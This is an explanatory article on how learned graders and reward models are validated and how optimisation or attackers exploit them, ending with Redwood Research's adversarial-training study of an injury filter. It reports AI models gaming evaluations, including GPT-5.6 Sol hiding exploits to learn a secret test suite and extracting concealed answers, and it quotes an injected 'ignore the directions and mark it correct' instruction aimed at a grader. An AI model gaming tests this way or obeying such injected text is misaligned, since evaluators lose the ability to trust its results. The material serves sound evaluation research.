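# Validating learned graders that will be optimised against or attacked

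## What a test on a representative sample certifies

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that scores or classifies inputs in place of a human judge. Companies that build large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) rely on graders because human judgement is slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM graders with a small pilot group of non-experts. In several cases the best graders matched or beat the non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

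A reward model scores how much people would like an output. To build one for e-mail summaries, a developer shows people pairs of summaries, records which they prefer, and trains a model to score the preferred one higher. An answer checker classifies answers as right or wrong. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open LLM Qwen 2.5 72B mark students' answers to science questions, using a reference answer and a marking scheme for each question. Its marks matched the human ones 76% of the time when the only options were correct and incorrect, and 57% of the time when there were five categories. A harmfulness judge classifies a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request as harmful or harmless. A filter, such as a spam filter, blocks whatever it classifies as unwanted. Chatbot companies put similar classifiers in front of their models to block, for instance,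 requests for help with weapons.

Learned graders are proxies for true quality, meaning the verdict we would get from careful human labels, a checkable answer or a stronger reference. Developers often validate a grader for one use and then put it to another. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how this happened with BLEURT, a learned metric for generated text. Its developers introduced it in 2020 to measure text quality, other researchers compared it with rival metrics in a public competition, and a year later another group tested it as a reward model by training a text generator to raise its score.

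### From human labels to error rates

Validation usually starts with a representative sample, meaning test inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution without regard to how the grader scores them. People label the sample, the developer keeps those labels out of the grader's training (hence "held-out labels"), and someone counts how often the grader and the people agree. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write programs that scan source code for bugs, provides real counts of this kind. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 judged whether warnings from those programs were spurious, and three people judged the same warnings independently. In the table, "positive" means "this warning is spurious", and the human verdict is the majority's.

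| | People: positive | People: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: positive** | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| **Judge: negative** | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| **Total** | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases on which the judge and people agree (95 of 100, or 95%). Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct (21 of 24, or 87.5%). The false positive rate is the share of cases people label negative that the judge calls positive (3 of 77, about 4%), and the false negative rate is the share of cases people label positive that the judge calls negative (2 of 23, about 9%). Recall, or sensitivity, is one minus the false negative rate, about 91%.

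Accuracy overstates a grader's skill when one class is common. On this sample, a judge that called every warning genuine would score 77%. Many researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by chance from their observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. Kappa for the table is 0.86.

Precision depends on how common positives are, so it describes the data set as well as the classifier, as Varoquaux notes in his lecture slides on evaluating classifiers. If both of the judge's error rates stayed the same but only 1% of warnings were spurious, its precision would drop from 87.5% to about 19%, because the genuine warnings it wrongly labelled spurious would outnumber the spurious ones it caught.

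When a grader returns a score instead of a verdict, these figures also depend on the threshold the developer picks. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Developers of reward models report a similar measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of labelled comparisons in which the better output gets the higher score. Both are averages over pairs. If one bad output in a thousand outscores every good one, and the grader orders everything else perfectly, the AUROC is still 0.999.

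Published validations of LLM judges tend to be small. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code such as calls to functions that do not exist, validated its judge on 138 hand-labelled replies. The judge agreed with the labels on 94% of replies, caught 93% of the inventions and had a precision of 0.89. The researchers labelled the replies without seeing the judge's output, but then rechecked every disagreement, which can raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

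Such figures are often compared with how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. By this measure, the judge looks nearly as good as another person. But a validator can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still miss most rare faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found this on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be grammatical and the other is not. LLM validators matched the majority of held-out human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). Yet 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and a panel of LLMs flagged only 1.7%. Even if every flag was right, the panel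 missed about two-thirds of the faults. When faults are rare, a validator that flags almost nothing will still agree with people on most items.

### The guarantee

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) explains how a held-out test bounds the true error rate. For a grader, this is the probability that it errs on a fresh case from D, the distribution that ordinary inputs and their correct labels come from. Suppose the grader is fixed before m labelled cases are drawn independently from D, and it makes k errors on them. Let p be the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in m cases is at least δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the grader's true error rate is at most p.

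The result holds for any D and any grader, however it works inside, but the bound can be loose. The *CheckerBench* judge missed two of 23 spurious warnings, so at 95% confidence its true miss rate could be as high as about 25%. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

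The theorem requires independent draws from D, which Langford calls the one unverifiable assumption in the model. It also requires the developer to choose the grader without knowledge of the test cases. A team that tries twenty prompts for its judge on the same labels and reports the best result violates this condition. The theorem bounds an average over D, so the bound applies to the grader's later work only if the new inputs also come from D and nobody has chosen them with the grader's verdicts in mind.

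Some researchers state this limit themselves. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by LLMs, used labels from another LLM, GPT-5 mini. Checking those labels by hand was too much work, so the researchers tested GPT-5 mini on TruthfulQA, a question set that already had human labels. It agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers and missed 0.46% of the wrong ones. The paper notes that this does not establish the accuracy of the labels on LongFact, its set of long factual answers, where GPT-5 mini had no reference answers to work from.

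The bound is simplest when the grader makes no mistakes on the test. A grader with error rate p makes no mistakes on m independent cases with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Setting e^(−pm) equal to 0.05 gives p = ln(20)/m, very nearly 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the drug may still cause them.

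A grader with no errors in 3,000 cases has a true error rate below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. That may be enough for a system that grades ordinary inputs one at a time. But if the error rate is 0.1% and someone searches through 10,000 candidates, the grader will get about ten of them wrong.

Even if the real error rate is below the 0.1% upper bound, a large search can still find an error. A grader that errs once in 10,000 cases has a 74% chance of making no mistakes on the 3,000-case test, but a search over 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of meeting at least one of its errors. To bring the 95% upper bound down to one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 labelled cases without a single mistake.

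The harm from those errors depends on their direction, which a single error rate doesn't show. The search loses almost nothing if the grader marks down one good answer among 10,000, but if the grader gives a bad answer the top mark, the search returns that answer.

### Four ways in which inputs reach a grader

How much of the test's guarantee still holds in use depends on optimisation pressure, the extent to which inputs reach the grader because it scores them well. There is no pressure if inputs are just sampled, as when users send their usual questions, the policy (the model that produces the outputs) answers each one once, and the grader's score is only logged. The test result then holds as long as the users and the policy stay the same.

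In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This involves no retraining, so the candidates are still ordinary draws from the policy and part of the guarantee survives. If the grader's average error rate is at most 0.1%, the chance that it errs on at least one of 16 candidates is at most 1.6%. At 1,000 candidates, this bound reaches 100% and rules out nothing. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between test and use, because developers judge reward models by averages over all scores, while at N = 64 about half of the winning answers come from the top 1%.

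The evidence on how often this does damage is mixed. Gui and colleagues found few cases in real pools of candidate answers where the very top scores went wrong, and all of them were in code generation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used much larger pools, with 10,000 scored responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The reward models scored correct responses higher on average, but the pattern of scores suggested that incorrect ones may dominate among the highest scores.

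Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. After many rounds of this, the policy may routinely write things that it would almost never have written at the start. If some odd style of answer made up one in a million of the original outputs, a sample of 3,000 almost certainly contained no example of it. Multiplying the old error rate by the number of candidates no longer gives a bound, because the candidates no longer come from D. Gehrmann describes an early instance of this problem, which is usually called reward hacking. Researchers trained text generators on metrics that counted the words shared with a reference text, and the generators began to produce disfluent text that scored well.

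An attacker doesn't sample inputs but writes one to get a wrong verdict. A spammer, for example, respells a word until the message gets through. The risk then depends on whether such an input exists and how much work it takes to find, and the average error rate limits neither. Deng and colleagues tried a mild version of this attack on their answer checker. They replaced students' answers with fixed strings, including "I don't know" and an instruction to ignore the directions and mark the answer correct, and the checker rejected more than 90% of them. The strings stayed the same from question to question, whereas a determined cheat would keep the wordings that worked and drop the rest.

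### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators count successes that a model gained by cheating can decide the headline result. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a secret test suite. In another it extracted concealed source code that stated the expected answer.

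METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

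A hidden test suite is ordinary code, so the difficulty affects task scoring in general, not only learned graders. It also varies greatly with the model under test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who checked a scorer only on work by the models that cheat least would learn little about its error rate on work by the others.

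## How searching against a grader changes the inputs it sees

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy, so we can calculate exactly which outputs the sampling favours. This calculation applies only partly to reinforcement learning, and not at all to an attacker who writes inputs by hand.

### Which outputs win

Suppose a policy answers the same question many times and the grader scores every answer. An answer's score quantile, u, is the share of the policy's answers that score below it, so an answer at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of them. Ordinary answers fall evenly between 0 and 1 on this scale if there are no ties.

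Now draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its quantile is below u only if all N quantiles are below u, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N u^(N−1). Let Q(u) be the mean true quality of answers at quantile u. The expected true quality of the winner is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues prove this identity, using a set-up they credit to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). At N = 1 the density is flat, and V(1) is the ordinary average that a representative sample estimates. At N = 64, about 47% of winners (1 − 0.99^64) come from the top 1% of scores. About one winner in 850 comes from the bottom 90% of scores, yet nine-tenths of the labels in a representative sample fall there.

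Only the order of the scores enters the formula. A grader that doubled or squared all its (positive) scores would pick the same winners.

A second identity gives the value of one more candidate:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

For any level u, u^N is the chance that the current winner lies below it, and 1 − u is the chance that the newcomer lies above it. The product is largest at u = N/(N+1). The effect of going from 64 candidates to 65 therefore depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile.

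If Q never falls, extra candidates never hurt on average. If Q rises and then falls towards the top, V(N) either rises to a peak and then falls, or falls from the start. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q. V(N) can have more than one turning point even when true quality is bounded, contrary to what Khalaf and colleagues claim. For example, a cubic Q that rises, falls and rises again can produce a V(N) that rises until N = 2, falls until N = 10 and rises from then on. Such a Q could come from averaging over easy and hard questions whose curves peak in different places.

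A developer can estimate V(N) for every N up to some limit K by drawing K answers to each question, labelling all of them and sorting them by score. In a random draw of N of these K answers, the one ranked j from the bottom has the highest score with probability C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average of the labels, weighted by these probabilities, estimates V(N).

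### Defects that a sample cannot show

Suppose the grader works well except among its very highest scores, where it rewards some kind of bad answer. Let d be the share of ordinary answers in this region. The defect can change the result only if at least one of the N candidates lands there, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N. Gui and colleagues use this to show that the defect changes V(N) by at most that probability times the gap in true quality between the best and worst possible answers.

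If d = 0.001, a representative sample of 500 answers contains 0.5 affected answers on average and has a 61% chance of containing none. If true quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the defect can lower the share of right answers by at most 0.1 percentage points when the policy answers once. The limit rises to 1.6 points at N = 16, 6.2 points at N = 64, and 63 points at N = 1,000. A defect that turns every answer in the region from right to wrong reaches these limits.

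A developer who will never draw more than 16 candidates can tolerate an undetected defect in the top 0.1% of scores.

A good result at one N is weak evidence about much larger ones. Gui and colleagues show that for any pool size K, there is a second quality curve that gives almost the same V(N) for every N up to K and then drops back to the average quality of an ordinary answer. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the pool size.

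### Reweighting ordinary labels

A developer who already has a labelled representative sample could try to reuse it by applying the identity, giving each labelled answer a weight of N u^(N−1) and taking the weighted average of the labels. Finding u is easy because the grader can score many unlabelled answers to the same question.

This gives the right result on average, but a few labels carry nearly all the weight. At N = 64, an answer at the very top has a weight of 64, while one in the middle has a weight of less than 10^(−17). The resulting loss of precision is usually summarised by Kish's effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If it is half the number of labels, the weighted estimate is about as good as one from half as many unweighted labels, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift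 Adaptation* (2020) explains. *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026) uses the effective sample size to correct a test statistic for unequal weights.

For best-of-N, the weights average 1 and their squares average N²/(2N − 1), so m labels have an effective sample size of about m(2N − 1)/N². This formula and the last column below are calculations from Kish's definition, not published results.

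| N | Winners from the top 1% of scores | Winners from the top 0.1% | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.4% | 438 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% | 121 |
| 64 | 47% | 6.2% | 31 |
| 256 | 92% | 23% | 8 |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% | 2 |

With 31 effective labels, a share of right answers near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the true margin may be wider. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a paper on attaching error margins to predictions, compared three ways of reweighting a sample that each reduced its effective size to 7/16 of the original, as best-of-4 does. When the extra weight fell on large scores, the variance was 12% higher than the variance calculated from Kish's effective size.

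Labelling winners directly is better. Labelling the winners of 1,000 separate best-of-64 runs gives a full 1,000 useful labels. This requires generating and scoring 64,000 answers, but no additional human work. The labels cover only one policy, though, and provide little information about best-of-1,000 runs.

Reweighting works only because the policy itself generates every best-of-N winner. Each output's weight is its new probability divided by its old one. That ratio is undefined if the old probability is zero, and if the old probability is tiny, the sample is unlikely to contain the output.

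Suppose a policy used to write a certain odd kind of answer once in a billion times and now writes it half the time. A sample of 1,000 old answers will almost certainly contain no example of it. The rest of the policy's behaviour has not changed, so every answer in the sample has the same weight, one half, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000. But the weighted average describes only the half of the new outputs that look like the old ones, and the developer cannot tell from the sample that the other half exists.

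A deliberate search can move much further from the ordinary distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best string they found had a probability of about 1 in 10^582 (a natural log-probability of about −1,340) under Llama 2-chat, an ordinary chatbot model.

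### When a high score stops being good news

In the simplest model, the score is true quality, which is bounded, plus an error independent of that quality. An extreme score can then come from a good answer or a large error. Whether Q falls near the top depends on how much rarer errors become as they get slightly larger.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, with true quality 1, and half are wrong, with true quality 0. A right answer scores 5 only if the grader's error is 4, and a wrong answer only if the error is 5. The odds that an answer scoring 5 is right are therefore the probability density of an error of 4 divided by that of an error of 5. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right under four error distributions, calculated from their density formulas with a scale of 1 unless stated otherwise.

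| Distribution of the error | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Gaussian, with scale 2 for wrong answers | 45% | 1.5% | almost 0% |

With Gaussian errors, each further unit of error cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. A high enough score therefore almost guarantees a right answer, and V(N) keeps rising towards the best possible quality. It rises slowly, because the highest score in a batch grows only with the square root of log N.

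Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate as they get larger, so every score above 1 gives the same odds, e to 1, and further search stops helping. Gui and colleagues show that V(N) levels off between average quality and the best possible quality.

When errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9. As the score rises, it therefore becomes less informative about quality, and the chance that the answer is right falls back towards 50%, reaching 51% at a score of 100. Best-of-N with a very large N then does no better than picking an answer at random, and worse than best-of-N with a moderate N. For this mix of answers, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 11 when errors follow Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, and between 22 and 24 with 5 degrees of freedom.

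The grader's correlation with true quality does not determine which of these patterns applies. A better correlation raises the curve and delays the fall, but cannot prevent it if the errors have heavy tails. Even if only a tiny share of outputs have heavy-tailed errors and the rest have Gaussian errors, V(N) eventually returns to average quality. Halving that share doubles the range of N over which the effect of the heavy-tailed errors is undetectable.

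Gui and colleagues prove that if the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, expected true quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the mix of good and bad outputs. If the density is not log-concave, expected quality falls as the score rises for some mix.

The results so far assume that the grader's errors are equally large on good and bad outputs. In the last row of the table, the errors on wrong answers have twice the spread, so although most wrong answers score low, they supply nearly all of the extreme scores. The grader still ranks a right answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, but as N grows, the share of right answers among the winners falls towards zero, well below the 50% from picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that with Gaussian errors, selection ends up at whatever quality level has the largest error variance.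 In one of their simulations, the grader that failed had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

This last case seems the most worrying for learned graders. Bad outputs can be bad in many ways, including ways absent from the grader's training data, so its errors on them may well vary more, though this is a suspicion that still needs to be tested by measurement.

### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

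The usual measure of how far reinforcement learning has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Call the starting policy π₀ and the trained one π. For each output y,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the original policy is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each output's probability, averaged over the trained policy's outputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if training has not changed the policy.

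Developers often train a policy to maximise its average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal solution is another reweighting of the starting policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where s(y) is the grader's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1, an output that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. With no penalty at all, the ideal policy writes only the top-scoring output.

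Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as before, because the output has only N chances to appear. Exponential reweighting has no such fixed limit. It also uses the size of the scores, not just their order as best-of-N does, so one extremely high score can have a large effect. If the scores are first converted to quantiles, the two methods produce similar distributions. Khalaf and colleagues drew a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable, and kept the best. The resulting distribution was within 0.007 nats of the exponential reweighting with the same average score.

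Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by N u^(N−1), and its KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winners. Because log u averages −1/N over winners, this gives log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.17 nats for N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when N is not too large and every output is improbable, as is normal for long answers.

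Reweighting quickly becomes impractical as KL divergence grows. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that reweighting a sample from one distribution to estimate an average over another takes about exp(KL) draws. That is about 24 labelled draws for best-of-64, about 22,000 for a policy that has moved 10 nats, and about 485 million for one that has moved 20.

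Reweighting starts to work at these numbers but is not yet precise. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which plays down rare but enormous ones. The mean squared error can therefore be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite. The paper's error bound contains a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as many draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that, with too few draws, the method will probably estimate certain quantities badly.

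A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the grader is still reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this does not always work. If the grader's scores for the starting policy's outputs have a heavy upper tail, then for any target average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose a policy is trained to produce outputs scoring above a high score t with probability 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average score. The KL divergence from the old policy is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the old probability. If the old probability was 1/t², a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.09 nats at t = 1,000 and under 0.0002 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the old probability was e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats however large t is.

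The new policy behaves as before on nearly every output but occasionally produces one with an enormous score. If the heavy tail comes from the grader's errors and not from true quality, the average score can rise without limit while average true quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Neither a low KL divergence nor a high average score would reveal it.

When errors and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, true quality under the ideal policy instead grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues say that errors and true quality do not seem to be independent in practice. They also found similar results without a KL penalty, when the optimiser picks at random among outputs that score above a rising threshold.

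It is unclear how often training would find such a policy. The theorem shows that one exists, but many other policies score well, and Kwa and colleagues think training will more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence. Capping the grader's score rules out this particular failure. They also found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and its scores on 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous but compatible with a light tail.

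Samples of that size can't show how rarer outputs score, so Kwa and colleagues also ran the search that found the one-in-10^582 string. Its score was only modestly high. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would move by 13.35 nats in KL divergence and raise its average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against an easy exploit of this kind in one reward model from 2023, but it doesn't rule out ordinary overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments in which true quality fell once the KL divergence grew too large.

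### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Later writers have applied his law to almost any measure that fails when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

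Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the failures by cause instead. Their regressional variant can arise from noise alone. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the winner's true quality is usually lower than its score. If true quality and error are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, outputs that score 4 have an average true quality of 2. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, on which the paper builds, calls this the most benign variant because the option with the highest score is still the best choice. That holds for Gaussian noise but, as the results on heavy tails show, not for all noise.

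In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. A defect in the top 0.1% of scores is an example. The relation may have been only an approximation that fitted ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

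Causal failures occur when someone changes the score by some means other than changing quality. Suppose careful answers tend to be long, and a grader has learned to favour length. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the policy already writes, and many of the long ones are long because they are careful. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad its answers, after which length is no longer the sign of care it was in the ordinary sample. Garrabrant notes that this kind of failure disappears if one only samples high-scoring cases and does not intervene to produce them, so best-of-N with a fixed policy avoids it.

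The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent's goal is unrelated to the measure it acts on across all possible cases, but becomes correlated with it among the cases the regulator selects. A representative sample of all cases would therefore not reveal the problem. Spam is an example of the adversarial variant, and no reweighting of ordinary messages predicts how often spammers will succeed. Garrabrant suggests that keeping the measure secret may help against adversaries of ordinary ability. Secrecy helps less if they can submit inputs and see the verdicts.

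## Redwood Research's injury filter: the test set against human attackers

A developer can let people attack the grader and record how long they take to make it fail, because reweighting ordinary inputs doesn't predict how well an attacker will do. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, did this with a filter that it also tested on a large representative sample. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports both measurements.

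The filter screened a language model's continuations of fan fiction. The model read three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the model wrote another. The researchers wanted an inexpensive stand-in for settings where a single failure would be a catastrophe, so they counted any sentence with an injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

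Illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries, whether to a person or an animal. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

### Data, threshold and false alarms

The researchers trained the classifier, a small language model called DeBERTa-v3-large, on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a three-sentence prompt plus a continuation. Injuries are rare in ordinary continuations, so the researchers used hand-written rules to find likely ones (for example, the word "sliced" near a sword but not near bread) and raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Labellers could answer yes, no or unsure, and the researchers trained the classifier to treat "unsure" as injurious.

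For the representative test set, the researchers drew 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each snippet and a third settled the 391 disagreements. The labellers found 2,447 injurious continuations, or 2.4%.

The researchers then set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. Raters compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and ties counted as half a win, so a filter that did no harm to quality would win 50% of the time. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that kept the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the win rate above 48%. At that threshold, the classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious.

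At that threshold, the filter also rejected about 25% of harmless sentences. This had little effect on story quality because the language model could write another sentence, and filtered continuations still won more than 49% of comparisons. But when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user gets no answer. This false positive rate would be too high for most products, and the low miss rates below depend on it.

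### Three rounds of attacks

Adversarial training means finding inputs that fool a model and then training the model on them. Redwood did this in three rounds, each with a different kind of attack.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it was injurious and the score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples, but labellers judged only 46% of them injurious. An attacker's opinion that an attack has worked is therefore poor evidence that it has.

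In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool offered replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the score. This round added 4,904 examples.

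For the comparison, the researchers trained four classifiers. The first used only ordinary stories, and each later one added the data from one more round. The researchers removed an ordinary snippet for every attack snippet they added, so the later classifiers did not benefit from a larger training set.

| Training data | Misses among 2,447 injurious cases | Harmless cases rejected | Minutes per successful attack, without tool | With tool |
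|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 2 | 25.5% | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| Plus handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | | |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | | |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last classifier was about twice as hard to fool as the first by the attack measurements, but the test set shows no difference between them.

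### Why the test set could not separate the classifiers

Two misses in 2,447 cases is a rate of 0.08%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.30%. Three misses give an interval from 0.03% to 0.36%. The true miss rates could therefore differ several-fold in either direction.

Even a perfect score for the last classifier would not have shown that it had a lower miss rate. If two classifiers have the same miss rate and make two independent misses between them, both misses come from the same classifier half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the miss rate, the researchers would have needed roughly 55,000 injurious cases for each classifier. At the natural rate of injuries, finding that many would have meant labelling more than two million snippets per classifier.

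The misses are so few that doubtful labels matter. The last classifier's two misses were a remark that a man "didn't look so good last time", which might describe someone drunk, and a mention of somebody's past life, which only implies a death. Changing either label would alter the count by as much as the largest difference between the classifiers. The test set's labellers also had no "unsure" option, because of a miscommunication with the company that supplied the labellers.

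The failures that contractors constructed don't make the test result wrong. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 100,000 accepted continuations were injurious with the first classifier in place, and about 2 in 100,000 with the last. Both confidence intervals reach down to zero, and the researchers think they are probably too narrow. Someone reading filtered stories at random would find one failure of the first classifier in about 33,000, on average, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to construct one.

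### Time to first failure as a measure

Because attack times are easy to distort, Redwood took several precautions. Each contractor attacked a new classifier each day, in random order, without knowing which one it was. The researchers collected 14 days of data so that every contractor spent at least three days on each classifier. They also rescaled the displayed scores so that the target looked the same for all four classifiers. Two other contractors checked whether each successful snippet was injurious, and a third broke ties.

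Random assignment matters because attackers differ in skill. If the best attackers had worked mostly on the first classifier, the later classifiers would have looked stronger than they were. The researchers also equalised the time spent on each classifier, rather than the number of snippets, so that differences in the contractors' strengths wouldn't bias the comparison.

Redwood divided the total time spent on a classifier by the number of successful attacks. This measure is often called "time to first failure", and the two are equal on average if successes come at a steady rate. But if an attacker spent an hour finding a trick and then reused it every ten minutes, the average time per success would be shorter than the time to the first success, and most of the successes would exploit the same weakness.

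The time needed to find a failure, including the 26-minute figure, also depends on the attackers' skill and tools. The rewriting tool cut the time by about 35% for the first classifier and 40% for the last. Redwood's researchers used different tactics from the contractors, and one researcher took about an hour to find a far more blatant failure, in which a character's heart explodes and he dies.

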